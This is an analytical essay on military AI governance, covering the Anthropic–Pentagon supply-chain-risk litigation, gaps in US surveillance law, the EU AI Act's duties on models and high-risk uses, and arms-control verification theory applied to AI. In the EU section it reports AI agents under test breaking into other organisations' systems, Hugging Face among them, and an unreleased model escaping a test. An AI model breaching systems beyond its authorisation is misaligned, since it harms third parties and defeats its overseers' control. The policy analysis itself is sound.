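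In Michael's other example, an unnamed Anthropic executive had asked a software vendor about the use of Claude in a live operation, which Michael took as a challenge. According to Judge Lin, the record does not show whether the executive was worried about the model's abilities, the law or the morality of the operation. Michael identified nothing that Anthropic did to stop the use, and Amodei told the Pentagon that the company had no objection. Still, a commander who hears that a supplier is asking questions may reasonably wonder whether the next version of the tool will work as expected.

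### Where the law runs out

An "any lawful use" contract restricts users only as much as the law does, and surveillance law has a well-known gap. In *Carpenter v. United States* (2018), the Supreme Court ruled that the government generally needs a warrant to get a week or more of someone's location history from a phone company. The Court did not say whether agencies may buy similar data from commercial brokers. In 2021, the Pentagon's Defense Intelligence Agency told a senator that it did not think the ruling applied to data it bought. In April 2024, the House of Representatives passed a bill barring intelligence and law-enforcement agencies from buying such data without a court order, but the Senate did not take it up.

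The agency also reported that its staff, who needed special approval to search Americans' location data, had received it only five times in two and a half years. This is some evidence that an agency can restrain itself, but the agency wrote the approval process and could change it.

A second weakness is that the user decides, at least at first, what the law allows. From 2006 to 2015 the National Security Agency, another part of the Pentagon, collected Americans' phone records in bulk under a statute on business records. Government lawyers considered this lawful, and a court that sat in secret agreed. In May 2015 a federal appeals court in New York held that Congress had never authorised the programme. A supplier whose contract allowed "any lawful use" in 2010 would have had no contractual ground to refuse to analyse those records, and the public would not have known about the request.

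Judges are also reluctant to examine military decisions. In 2010 the US Court of Appeals for the District of Columbia Circuit refused to hear claims by the owners of a Sudanese pharmaceutical factory destroyed by American missiles in 1998. The same court later heard part of the Anthropic dispute, and in April 2026 it declined to suspend the Pentagon's action against the company. It weighed the company's possible losses against "judicial management" of how the military obtains AI during a war, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. Hegseth's supporters can reasonably call this deference proper, but it weakens their claim that the law is a sufficient check, because a legal limit that no court will apply depends on the good faith of the people it binds.

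Policy is easier to change than law, and the limits on autonomous weapons are mostly in Directive 3000.09, which a defence secretary can revise. Hegseth's memorandum shows how quickly policy can change. Before January 2026 the Pentagon had worked with Anthropic for about two years under a usage policy that contained both restrictions, and its security agency had given the company a top-secret clearance after an 18-month investigation.

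Supporters of "any lawful use" can reasonably reply that voters and legislators should close these gaps. A law banning the purchase of location data or requiring a person to approve every strike would bind every supplier and agency, whereas Anthropic's terms bind only users of Claude. Critics answer that Congress has had years to address purchased data and has not done so. It is still an open question who should decide until Congress acts. A company's refusal is a weak substitute for a statute, but it does not prevent Congress from passing one, and it can draw attention to the gap in the law.

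### Two designations under two statutes

The Pentagon could have ended the dispute by switching suppliers, and Amodei repeatedly offered to help with the change. Instead, at a meeting on 24 February, Hegseth gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept "all lawful uses". Anthropic refused, although he had threatened to label it a supply-chain risk, or possibly to use the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that lets the government direct private production, to make it supply Claude without restrictions.

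On 27 February President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology. About an hour later Hegseth announced that no company doing business with the military could do any business with Anthropic. The Pentagon then issued formal designations under two laws. Congress wrote both laws to keep tampered equipment out of government systems, and they differ mainly in whose tampering they cover.

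| | 10 U.S.C. § 3252 | 41 U.S.C. § 4713 |
|---|---|---|
| Source of the risk | "An adversary" | "Any person" |
| What that party might do | Sabotage a national-security system, maliciously add unwanted functions or "otherwise subvert" it | Sabotage a product, maliciously add unwanted functions, extract data or "otherwise manipulate" it |
| Court and date | Northern District of California, 27 August 2026 | D.C. Circuit, 25 September 2026 |
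| Result | Anthropic won | The Pentagon won, 2-1 |
| On free speech | The government punished public criticism | The Pentagon acted on the refusal of a contract term |
| On fair procedure | Anthropic had no chance to object beforehand | Anthropic had prompt notice and a fair chance to respond |

Judge Lin held that § 3252 is aimed at covert acts and does not cover a company that openly insists on its contract terms. Michael had warned that Anthropic might alter or shut off Claude during an operation, but the Pentagon later conceded that this was not its real concern and argued instead that a future version might contain hidden changes. Judge Lin was not persuaded, because the Pentagon tests each new version and decides when to install it. She also pointed out that Michael had emailed Amodei on 4 March, the day after the formal designation, to say that the two sides were "very close" to a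 deal.

The judge's ruling covered Trump's and Hegseth's orders as well as the designation. The government conceded that no statute allowed Hegseth to forbid military contractors from doing unrelated business with Anthropic. Lee, Ramsden and Baptista (2026), lawyers at Jones Walker, report that she entered final judgment for Anthropic and vacated the designation.

The other statute sent Anthropic's challenge directly to the D.C. Circuit. At the hearing in May, two judges were as concerned about the technology as about the company's motives. Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* reports that Judge Gregory Katsas worried that the model might not work as the government wanted, and Judge Neomi Rao called the model "a fundamental black box".

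In the D.C. Circuit's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026), Katsas, writing for the majority and joined by Rao, gave three reasons for upholding the exclusion. The first was that Anthropic trains restrictions into Claude that stop it from doing certain tasks. The second was that these restrictions had blocked requests from government users more than once. The third was that a dispute over whether the contract barred the use of Claude in an overseas operation had left the Pentagon unsure that the model would perform as needed.

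These reasons apply to the second problem described above, a model that refuses. A contract that allows any lawful use does not guarantee that the model will do what a Pentagon user asks. Judge Lin interpreted some of the same evidence differently. She discussed refusals that staff at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention encountered while using the commercial version of Claude, a problem Anthropic worked with the agency to fix. She treated this as an ordinary customer complaint, whereas Katsas treated refusals of government requests as evidence of a risk. A refusal at a health agency is weak evidence about the military version, which has different safeguards, but it does show that the company's training can unintentionally stop a lawful task.

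Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented. Bloomberg Government reported that she had called Hegseth's decision "a spectacular overreach" at the May hearing. Notice & Comment, a blog of the *Yale Journal on Regulation*, points out that the Pentagon invoked a rarely used statute when it could have wound down the relationship through ordinary procurement channels.

On 13 October Anthropic asked for a rehearing by the same three judges or the full court. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026), it argues that the majority's reading gives the defence secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors without any evidence of hostility. It also argues that Hegseth skipped the notice Congress required before a designation. The law lets an agency delay notice for urgent national security reasons, so this part of the case depends on whether there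 was any urgency. Anthropic says it received the formal determination, dated 3 March, on 19 March.

Frazier (2026), in *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc*, criticises the majority for relying on a dictionary for key parts of its ruling when Congress's words suggest that the law was meant for a different kind of threat. The phrase "any person" helps the Pentagon, since it plainly covers an American company. It is less clear whether openly training a model to decline some tasks counts as manipulating it in the way the statute describes, because "sabotage" and "maliciously", which come first in the statute's list, suggest something more hostile.

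By 20 November, the full court had not decided whether to rehear the case. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, predicted that day that it probably would, based on three major cases since 2018 in which the court reversed rulings that had favoured the executive branch. Three cases are a small sample, and the judges may be more cautious about a military decision in wartime.

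### What the rulings mean for suppliers' limits

Neither court held that suppliers are barred from restricting how the military uses their products, or that the Pentagon must accept such restrictions. Judge Lin said no one disputed that the Pentagon could choose its own AI vendor, and her ruling does not stop it from lawfully ending its contracts with Anthropic. The courts disagreed about what the government may do to a company beyond refusing to buy from it.

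As long as the D.C. Circuit's ruling stands, the Pentagon can keep Claude out of its own systems and out of its contractors' work for it. Judge Lin's ruling removes the wider penalties, so other agencies may buy Claude, and defence contractors may use it for unrelated work. A company that refuses to allow "any lawful use" therefore risks losing all its Pentagon work, including work that its limits would never have affected. That threat alone would probably make a start-up that sells mainly to the military agree to the term.

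The majority's reasoning could also affect companies that have signed. Every major developer trains its models to refuse some requests, and the government conceded in California that Anthropic's technology is no riskier than any other "black box" model. OpenAI says it keeps full discretion over the safety software around its model. If that software blocked a lawful military request, the first two of Katsas's three reasons would apply to OpenAI too. The third would apply after any serious argument about what a contract allows. The defence secretary would still have to make a formal determination before such a company became a supply-chain risk, but the opinion would make that determination easier to defend.

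The courts did not decide whether the law allows using Claude for bulk analysis of Americans' purchased records or letting it choose targets. They also did not say what "any lawful use" covers when lawyers disagree about the law. The protection the phrase offers depends on these questions, which are likely to reach a judge only if somebody outside the government learns of a particular use and has the right to sue.

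### The missile brigade under "any lawful use"

This clause in the contract allows the model to write the page at six in the morning, rank the six launchers for an officer, and inform the nuclear advisers at noon. It also allows the model to direct drones that search the forest and choose which launchers to hit, once senior officials have reviewed the weapon or the deputy secretary has waived the review. The supplier has no say in these uses, and the officers do not need to check whose model they are using.

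The law of armed conflict applies to the strikes and requires attackers to take feasible precautions to verify that a target is military. Suppose the radar analyst had marked one vehicle as a "possible" launcher, the model left out "possible", and the officer ordered a strike that destroyed a timber lorry and killed its driver. A court would judge the officer on the information reasonably available at the time. This principle is often traced to the trial of Lothar Rendulic, a German general. In 1948 an American tribunal acquitted him of unlawfully laying waste to northern Norway because he had honestly believed that Soviet troops were about to attack.

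An officer who had no reason to doubt the page has probably broken no law, and neither has the developer. That might change if the officer knew that the model often dropped qualifications and could have opened the original report in seconds. So the law can hold a careless reader responsible, but it barely addresses the error itself. As models become more accurate, it becomes more reasonable for an officer not to check, and so harder to hold anyone responsible for the rare mistake.

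Even less law applies at noon, because the rules on targeting do not cover what advisers tell a president about another country's intentions. The 2024 national-security framework, which requires human involvement in actions critical to informing a decision on nuclear use, might apply to the page, but it is a presidential policy, and it is unclear whether breaking a policy makes a use unlawful. OpenAI's contract mentions "Department policy" separately from law and regulation, which suggests that its drafters did not assume the word "lawful" was enough.

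The same gap affects the launch itself. If a president withdrew the framework, no statute with a penalty would forbid the Pentagon from connecting the model to a launch system, because Congress's 2024 provision is only a statement of policy. Supporters of "any lawful use" can fairly say that Congress should close this gap, and that the company terms made public so far do not mention nuclear command and control either. Congress already has a draft in the 2023 bill against funding autonomous launch systems, which did not pass but would have bound the Pentagon whichever company's model it used.

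## The view that general models need duties of their own, besides rules on their uses

Supporters of "any lawful use" want legislators to set the limits on AI, and the European Union's legislators have tried harder than most to do so. The EU's AI Act, in force since August 2024, regulates particular uses and places separate duties on companies that make general-purpose models. According to European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), the European Commission, the EU's executive, proposed in 2021 to sort AI systems by risk. The Parliament and the member states' governments then added a chapter on general-purpose models.

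Defenders of regulating both models and their uses think that neither set of rules is enough alone. Rules on uses apply too late to prevent harms that occur before anyone has chosen a use, such as the theft of a dangerous model. Rules on models cannot distinguish a hiring tool from a bedtime-story generator when both run on the same model.

The Act separates a *model*, such as GPT, from a *system* built on it, such as ChatGPT. A *provider* develops a model or system, or has one developed, and supplies it under its own name. A *deployer* is an organisation that uses a system in its work.

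### Nine banned practices

Article 5 bans nine practices, including social scoring, scraping faces from the internet to build recognition databases, and inferring the emotions of employees or students. Most of these bans depend on a purpose or an effect, whatever the technology, as the amended text in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) shows.

If an employer records video calls and asks a general-purpose model to judge from people's faces who is unhappy at work, the employer breaks the ban on inferring emotions in the workplace, but the model's developer does not unless it supplied a system for that specific purpose. An airline could lawfully use the same model to notice that a pilot was falling asleep, because the ban exempts medical and safety reasons.

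The ninth ban, which began to apply on 2 December 2026, covers AI that makes child sexual abuse material or sexual images of real people without their consent. It works differently from the other bans. It applies to systems intended to make such material, and also to systems that are merely capable of it if users can readily get the material and the provider lacks reasonable safeguards. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), the amending law known as the Digital Omnibus, gives examples of safeguards, including training the model to refuse, filtering its output and detecting abuse. A user breaks the ban only by using a system to make such material.

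This design suits dual-role systems better than the older bans do, because nobody has to decide what an image generator is "for". The provider is responsible for its safeguards, and the user is responsible for their own purpose. The rule is still not a bright line, because someone has to judge whether the safeguards are "reasonable and adequate".

### High-risk uses and the provider's intentions

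High-risk systems, the category below the banned ones, are legal but carry heavy duties, including risk management, technical documentation, record-keeping and human oversight. Under Article 6, a system is high-risk if it is a safety component of a product that already needs outside certification, or is such a product itself. It is also high-risk if it serves one of the uses listed in Annex III, which covers areas such as education, employment, credit, policing and border control.

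Whether a system falls under Annex III depends on its *intended purpose*, which Article 3 defines as the use the provider intends, as described in its instructions, advertising and technical documents. The provider therefore classifies its own product, and national authorities can check the classification. Arthur Cox's *EU AI Act Commission draft guidelines high-risk AI systems* adds that the provider must classify the system before it goes on sale, and that a system can be high-risk even if nobody uses it for its intended purpose.

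Rules based on intended use work well for a program that only sorts CVs, but the provider of a chatbot can say that it intends no particular use. Under the European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), a system would be high-risk if its provider presents it as suitable for almost anything and does not consistently exclude high-risk uses. Excluding those uses in the terms of service would not help a company whose advertising shows recruiters using the product. The law firm DLA Piper (2026) notes that many providers of general systems advertise them for human resources, legal research and public-sector decisions, and expects it to be hard for providers to show that they have excluded high-risk uses.

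Under the Commission's reading, developers have a strong reason to forbid hiring or credit scoring clearly and in every document. Excluding certain uses contributed to Anthropic losing its Pentagon work, but in Europe it can exempt a company from the high-risk duties. The guidelines were still a draft when the Commission's consultation closed in July 2026. They are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle what the Act means.

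### When a summary of a job application becomes high-risk

A software company might build a chatbot on a general-purpose model to help employers with job applications. Annex III covers systems that analyse and filter applications or evaluate candidates, so the chatbot would fall within the list. Article 6(3) could still exempt it if it poses no significant risk of harm, for instance because it does not materially influence a decision.

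The European Commission's *Article 6*, an official copy of the provision, lists the four kinds of task that can qualify:

- a narrow procedural task
- improving the result of work that a person has already completed
- detecting patterns in past decisions, or departures from them, without replacing or influencing the human assessment unless a person properly reviews it
- preparing for an assessment that belongs to an Annex III use

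A system that profiles people is always high-risk, even if it performs one of these tasks. Profiling, a term the Act takes from EU data-protection law, means automatically processing personal data to evaluate someone, for example by predicting how well they will do their job.

| What the chatbot does | Likely status | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Copies names, dates and qualifications into a form | Exempt | Narrow procedural task |
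| Corrects the grammar of a recruiter's finished assessment | Exempt | Improves completed human work |
| Translates applications | Exempt | Preparatory task |
| Condenses each application to five lines, for recruiters who also read the original | Uncertain | Preparatory, unless the summary steers the decision |
| Condenses each application to five lines, so that recruiters need not read the original | Probably high-risk | The summary can determine who gets an interview |
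| Scores applicants or describes their strengths and weaknesses | High-risk | Profiling |

The two rows on summaries are the hardest. Software that shortens an application has to leave something out, and if it leaves out a forklift licence, the applicant may not get the job. The software does the same thing in both rows, but the provider describes it differently to customers. A product advertised as a replacement for reading CVs has a different intended purpose from one whose instructions tell recruiters to open every file. According to Data Protection Report's *Is my use case a high-risk AI system* (2026), the Commission's draft gives examples of exempt and non-exempt systems for each Annex III purpose, which should settle how some borderline products are classified.

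The classification stays the same even if a recruiter makes the final choice. Mondaq's *EU AI Act Commission draft guidelines on classification of high-risk AI systems* explains that human involvement cannot change a system's intended purpose. Human oversight is one of the duties that apply to high-risk systems, so adding it does not exempt a system from those duties. People who would reserve only the final decision for humans would leave the summary unregulated because they would treat it as support.

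The US Office of Management and Budget used a different test in an April 2025 memorandum to civilian federal agencies. It called AI "high-impact" if its output served as a principal basis for a decision that significantly affected people's rights or safety, whether or not a human oversaw it. The agency using the AI, not the seller, made that judgment. If federal recruiters read every application in full and glanced at AI summaries, the summaries would probably not be a principal basis for their decisions. If the recruiters stopped reading the applications and relied on the summaries, the same software would become high-impact.

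The American test is closer to what causes the harm, but recruiters can gradually cross the line without anyone noticing, and the agency that wants the tool also classifies it. A provider's intended purpose can differ from what recruiters do, but an outsider can find it in published documents.

### Who is responsible when the purpose changes

Suppose the provider of an ordinary chatbot rules out hiring in all its documents, and a logistics company sets the chatbot up to screen applicants anyway. Under Article 25, a company that changes a system's intended purpose so that it becomes high-risk takes over the provider's duties. The logistics company would have to test and document a product it did not build. The original provider must normally supply the information the new one needs, but Article 25 lifts this obligation if the original provider clearly ruled out high-risk uses. The logistics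 company could therefore have to meet all the duties without any right to the original provider's help. The Commission is preparing separate guidelines on Article 25.

Wang and colleagues think a law can handle many companies in a supply chain as long as someone is liable in the end. They think it is harder to work out who did what. American product law usually holds the maker of a component liable only if the component was defective or its maker took a substantial part in building the final product. A court can examine a car's brakes separately from the car, but once someone has fine-tuned a model, nobody can cleanly separate the original from the changes.

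The Commission's July 2025 guidelines on general-purpose models suggest that a company that modifies a model becomes the provider of a new model if the modification uses more than a third of the computation that trained the original. If the original took 10²⁵ operations, the threshold is about 3.3 × 10²⁴. A company that fine-tunes a model on its old job applications would use a tiny fraction of that, so it would be responsible for its hiring system while the developer remained responsible for the model.

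### What the Act requires of model makers

Article 53 applies to nearly all general-purpose models. Providers must keep technical documentation, give companies that build on the model enough information to understand its abilities and limits, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. Providers that release a model under a free and open licence are exempt from the documentation duties, unless the model poses a systemic risk.

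The Act uses *systemic risk* to mean large-scale harm that arises from the abilities of the most advanced models and can spread through everything that companies build on them. It presumes that a model has such abilities if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations. Article 55 requires providers of these models to test them, including with simulated attacks, assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents, and protect the models and their infrastructure from intruders.

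Most providers can follow a code of practice for these duties, and its requirements do not depend on a customer's plans for the model. The code names four systemic risks that every signatory to its safety chapter must examine: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, loss of control over AI, cyberattacks, and harmful manipulation. According to the European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026), a provider must also decide who oversees systemic risk, who owns each risk, who supports and monitors the work, and who provides assurance that it is done properly.

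Article 53 also makes the rules on uses workable. The software company behind the recruitment chatbot has to document its system, which it cannot do without information about the underlying model. Even someone who wanted to regulate only applications would have a reason to require model makers to provide that information. The right to it is less useful to the logistics company, which only adapted a finished chatbot and may not count as having built a system on the model.

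### The argument for regulating only applications

Wang and colleagues doubt that anyone can evaluate a general model well enough to base much regulation on the result. Evaluators can test a single-purpose CV classifier, like the radar classifier, against known answers and reproduce one another's results. Tests of general models measure broad abilities such as reasoning, often with multiple-choice questions that look little like real work, and a change of prompt can alter the outcome. On this view, evaluators can see harm only by examining the model together with its application.

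Wang and colleagues make the same criticism of SB 1047, a California bill, vetoed by the governor, that would have required developers to assess before release whether a model could cause or enable critical harm. They also point out that the law seldom holds makers of general tools responsible for what users do with them. Telephone companies, for example, are not liable for crimes people plan by phone.

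Supporters of this view reply that some harms do not come through an application that a regulator could inspect. A criminal who uses a model to break into a hospital's network will not register that use or state an intended purpose. A thief who copies a model can remove its safeguards. An error in a model can also reach thousands of products before any of their makers notices it.

A more direct example came in 2026, when AI agents under test at OpenAI and Anthropic broke into other organisations' systems. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reports that the EU's technology chief cited the hacking of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models, by OpenAI's agents and warned that such incidents were likely to recur. Because no customer had chosen a harmful use, a rule limited to applications would not have covered these incidents.

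Wang and colleagues accept model-level rules as a last resort, when three conditions hold: rules on uses are impractical; the risk is severe, plausible and due to the technology itself; and the benefits of the rule exceed its harms. Article 55 seems to meet the first two for cyberattacks and loss of control. The third is harder to judge, because the 10²⁵ threshold covers many models that will never do anything dangerous. These conditions would not justify regulating hiring through the model, since a regulator can inspect a recruitment product directly.

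The incidents also expose a gap in the Act. Article 2(8) excludes research, testing and development before a model or system goes on the market. If an unreleased model escapes from a test, its developer can argue that the Act did not yet apply, although such escapes best justify duties on models. The Commission could answer that the exclusion does not cover testing in real-world conditions, but that is easier to defend when a company intended a real-world test than when an agent escaped by itself.

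### How companies could classify their way out

Rui-Jie Yew and colleagues studied what they call "avoision", or how companies might avoid the Act's duties without plainly breaking it. A company can try to stay outside the Act, qualify for an exemption, or keep its product out of a stricter category. Wang and colleagues, who cite this work, highlight the geographical route, in which companies avoid the requirements while still serving European customers. The Act covers foreign systems if people use their output in the EU, but it covers model makers only if they place a model on the EU market. A developer could therefore have some incentive to supply a model elsewhere and let another company bring only its output to Europe.

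An easier option for the recruitment company is to call its summaries preparatory and declare itself exempt under Article 6(3). It would have to write down its reasoning before selling the product and register it in an EU database. The Commission had proposed dropping the registration requirement, but the final Digital Omnibus kept a simpler version. National authorities can also ask to see the reasoning. A false declaration therefore leaves a record, but someone has to check that record to discover it.

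The company might also split its product into small programs, one to extract data, one to summarise and one to rank, and claim the exemption for the first two. According to the law firm Freshfields, the Commission's draft would block most of this by requiring connected programs to be assessed together and exempting only components that are genuinely separable, do purely procedural or preparatory work and do not contribute to the high-risk purpose.

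Under the Digital Omnibus, a company that lawfully sold one unit of a high-risk system before a cut-off date may keep selling the same type without meeting the new requirements, as long as its design stays the same. This helps the maker of a fixed classifier more than the maker of a chatbot, because replacing a chatbot's underlying model every few months would probably count as a significant design change. The exception may also encourage some employers to keep an outdated model.

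Some companies will misclassify their products by honest mistake. In 2023 the German organisation appliedAI classified 106 business AI systems under a draft of the Act and could not tell whether about 40% of them were high-risk or not. The later exemptions and guidelines may have lowered that share. Nobody can yet measure how often companies exploit the exemptions, because the high-risk duties have not taken effect.

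### What the EU can enforce now

The Digital Omnibus, in force since 27 July 2026, postponed the high-risk rules because national authorities and technical standards were not ready. The European standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025, and by October 2026 they had published only one harmonised standard, which covers quality management.

| Part of the Act | Start date |
|---|---|
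| First eight bans | February 2025 |
| Duties on general-purpose models | August 2025, with enforcement by the Commission from 2 August 2026 |
| Ban on non-consensual sexual images | 2 December 2026 |
| High-risk uses in Annex III | 2 December 2027, postponed from August 2026 |
| High-risk AI in regulated products | 2 August 2028, postponed from August 2027 |

For the next year, the EU can enforce its bans and its duties on models, but not its rules on high-risk uses such as hiring. Wang and colleagues recommend nearly the opposite.

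The Commission can now fine a model provider up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Mätzler reports in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that the Commission's AI Office sent its first formal requests on 24 August, three weeks after gaining these powers. Uuk reports that the Commission has since asked OpenAI and Anthropic how many incidents occurred, where they affected the EU, and what the companies changed afterwards. In an open letter, three civil-society groups and several researchers complain that the most demanding duties rest on providers' own declarations. They ask the EU to build the capacity to check those declarations, including claims about computing power and test results.

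Under the Digital Omnibus, the AI Office will generally supervise a system if the same corporate group built both the system and the general-purpose model underneath it. National authorities will supervise most other systems. If OpenAI sold its own recruitment assistant in the Netherlands, the AI Office would usually check it, but a Dutch authority would check a start-up's assistant built on the same model. The two regulators could reach different conclusions about nearly identical products.

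### Armed forces and products that serve both sides

Article 2(3) of the EU AI Act excludes AI systems supplied or used "exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes", whether a ministry or a private contractor does the work. Recital 24, part of the introductory text that guides the Act's interpretation, explains how this exclusion applies to systems with more than one role.

| Situation | Does the Act apply? |
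|---|---|
| A company sells a system only to armed forces | No |
| A company sells one system to armed forces and civilian customers | Yes, to the company and the civilian uses, but not to the military use |
| An army adopts a system made for civilians | Not to the army's use |
| The police or a relief agency borrows a military system, even temporarily | Yes, and the borrower must make sure that it complies |

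The exclusion applies to each use separately, so officials need not decide whether a chatbot is a military product. EU governments also avoid giving the EU power over their defence, which they guard closely. But applying the exclusion depends on someone knowing which use is under way. If an army's logistics office and a civilian relief agency share one system during a flood, the Act could cover a map when the agency reads it but not when the army does.

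The exclusion refers to AI systems and does not mention general-purpose models. A developer that sells a model to the public must therefore meet the duties in Articles 53 and 55, even if an army uses the same model. These duties are the only part of the Act likely to affect military AI, and the effect is indirect.

France is the only EU member with nuclear weapons. If its forces produced the page about the missile brigade, the Act would not apply to either reading of it. The model's developer would have tested for systemic risks, but the code's category of nuclear risk mainly concerns people who want to build or use weapons with a model's help. A model that habitually dropped the word "possible" could pass every such test. If the developer knew of the habit, though, Article 53 could require it to warn companies that build on the model, in documents that a defence contractor might also read.

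A defence ministry could also borrow the idea behind Article 25, which makes a company responsible when it gives a system a more dangerous purpose. An equivalent military rule would have to cover documents as well as software, because in the missile-brigade example only the reader changes. Before using a page written for conventional targeting, the nuclear staff would have to check it against the original radar report. The duty would then fall on people who know that the purpose has changed.

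## Can anyone tell which use is being made?

Use-based rules work only if somebody can see the use. A nuclear adviser who picks up a page that a model wrote for a targeting staff knows that its purpose has changed, but the company that built the model and rival governments probably do not. Rival governments have the hardest time seeing the use, and scholars of arms control have studied their problem the longest.

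### What inspectors need to see, and what they learn

The political scientists Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe point out that almost every technology has both military and civilian uses, so dual use alone cannot explain why governments have managed to limit some weapons but not others. They explain the difference with two properties.

*Distinguishability* is how easily an observer can tell a technology's military use from its civilian one. It depends on what the technology looks like, how people make and deploy it, and how quickly they could convert it from one use to the other. A battleship has heavy guns and armour that no cargo ship needs, but a fermenter can produce beer, vaccines or germs for a weapon. *Proving the Negative* (Daley, 2026) uses the fermenter example to explain the theory.

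*Integration* is how widely and deeply a technology is used across military and civilian life. Inspectors at a uranium enrichment plant learn little beyond the country's nuclear programme, but inspectors at a drone factory may also learn how the country makes its best batteries, how many drones it could build in a war, and what weaknesses its other drones share.

Low distinguishability means inspectors have to see more, and high integration means the inspected country reveals more. Governments can often work around one of these problems, but Vaynman and Volpe call the combination a "dead zone" for arms control. They tested the idea on 24 technologies that states have used to arm themselves in modern times. Some changed category over the years, so there were 29 cases.

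| | Few uses (low integration) | Many uses (high integration) |
|---|---|---|
| **Easy to tell apart** | Best prospects. 2 cases: long-range rockets since 1970, early satellites | Little inspection needed, which is fortunate because it would reveal a lot. 16 cases, including warships, aircraft and artillery |
| **Hard to tell apart** | Intrusive inspection needed, but tolerable. 6 cases, including nuclear and chemical technology | Dead zone. 5 cases: cyber weapons, recent drones, motor vehicles, modern biotechnology, satellites since 1970 |

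Vaynman and Volpe found only one arms control agreement in the dead zone, the Biological Weapons Convention, and it has no system for verifying compliance.

Five cases are not many, and deciding whether a technology is "easy to tell apart" takes judgment. The list also leaves out technologies that only support weapons, such as communications equipment. A language model that summarises intelligence is closer to those than to a warship, so applying the theory to AI goes beyond the cases Vaynman and Volpe tested. They say that including supporting technologies would have made their results look stronger, because no agreements limit them, but they concede that governments had little reason to want such limits.

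### Missile silos and anti-satellite weapons

The history of rockets and satellites is the best evidence for the theory, because the same two governments succeeded with one and failed with the other.

In 1964 the United States and the Soviet Union discussed a freeze on ballistic missiles. The Soviet space programme used the same boosters and launch sites as the military, so the Americans wanted inspectors at both kinds of site, and the Soviets refused. By the early 1970s, space rockets had grown larger and took off from well-known sites with a lot of supporting equipment, while the military was putting its missiles in hardened underground silos. American analysts could now tell the two apart in satellite photographs. The United States stopped demanding inspections, and the two countries agreed on limits for long-range missiles.

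Military uses of spacecraft became harder to recognise over time. The Outer Space Treaty of 1967 banned nuclear weapons in orbit without any inspections, because American officials were confident that they could recognise an orbiting bomb. After the Apollo programme ended, crewed spaceflight turned to space stations, whose spacecraft regularly manoeuvred close to one another and docked. A craft that can dock with a satellite to repair it can also wreck it. When the United States and the Soviet Union tried to ban anti-satellite weapons in 1978, Soviet negotiators repeatedly asked to include the Space Shuttle. The Americans insisted that the shuttle was not a weapon but struggled to find a way to prove it. A 1984 Reagan administration report accepted that inspections could help in principle, but judged that they would reveal too much about American military and civilian satellites. Three rounds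 of talks failed between 1978 and 1989.

The anti-satellite talks had already stalled before the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan in December 1979, so the damage it did to relations between the two countries doesn't explain the stall. In June of that year, the same governments had still been able to sign SALT II, a treaty limiting long-range missiles and bombers.

### Rules on behaviour

Vaynman and Volpe put AI in the "dead zone" for arms control, because the military and civilian versions of a system may differ only in their code, and a government that let inspectors read the code might reveal commercial secrets and details of other weapons. For technologies like this, they suggest that governments try to manage what states do rather than what they possess. They acknowledge that other states could then respond only after the damage is done.

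The historical evidence for this advice is mixed. Scharre and Lamberth (2022), in *Artificial Intelligence and Arms Control*, compare many past attempts at arms control and find that complete bans on a weapon have usually lasted longer than rules allowing it for some purposes. Early twentieth-century governments tried to limit how submarines and bombers could attack, without banning either, and the limits collapsed in wartime. The ban on using poison gas in war did better, although the 1925 protocol that contains it does not provide for inspections. Germany murdered people with gas on a huge scale in the Second World War but did not use it against powers that could retaliate in kind. Scharre and Lamberth conclude that fear of retaliation restrains armies more than legal penalties do.

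A rule on behaviour therefore works best if the victim can recognise a violation and respond. "No AI may choose targets" fails this test, because a strike looks the same to its victims whether an officer or a model picked the target. "Nobody may attack early-warning satellites" comes much closer to passing, because a satellite's owner would soon know that it had stopped working and could often find out why, without needing to know what software the attacker used. Such a rule could reduce the danger from entanglement, whoever or whatever recommends the attack. It would not address the missing word in the missile-brigade example, which nobody outside the advisers' room could observe.

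### Four places to look

Hickey (2024), who worked at OpenAI, applied the theory to general-purpose models in *The GPT Dilemma*. Hickey argued that distinguishability changes as a model moves from development into use, so an observer should look for differences at each of four points in that process.

The first is the model's *inputs*, meaning data, algorithms and computing power. Hickey rates algorithms as very hard to tell apart, since companies keep the details secret and a finished model fits in fairly small files. Data is little better, because the text used for initial training is too general to reveal a purpose, although satellite images used for fine-tuning would reveal more. Computing power offers the most promise, because only one company, ASML in the Netherlands, makes the machines needed for the most advanced chips, and large training runs use a great deal of electricity and water.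 But this evidence can show that somebody is training a large model without showing the model's purpose.

The problem at the second point, *capabilities*, gets worse as models improve. A model that handles customer complaints can also analyse intelligence reports. Other governments know roughly how far a missile can fly, but even a model's developer has to test it to learn what it can do, and armies run their tests in secret.

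It is easier to tell which use is being made at the third point, *use cases*, if the model is connected to military equipment. Hickey gives software a medium rating and hardware a high one. His example is Aegis, an American missile-defence system. In 2009 Vladimir Putin supported its deployment because it would have been of little use against Russia's missiles. A general model might learn to predict the path of a long-range missile as well as a short-range one, but the interceptor still could not reach it. Observers can therefore learn something about the owner's intentions from the hardware's limits that they could not learn from the software.

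The last point is *deployment*, or how far civilian progress carries over into military strength. If a 10% improvement in civilian models makes military systems 2% better, Hickey's ratio is 0.2, and outsiders can still treat the two as fairly separate. At a ratio of 0.9, each commercial release improves military systems almost as much as civilian ones. In 2024 Hickey judged the ratio to be low because armed forces made little use of general models. GenAI.mil and the language models in Maven have probably raised it a good deal since then, so by Hickey's measure the two uses have become harder to tell apart.

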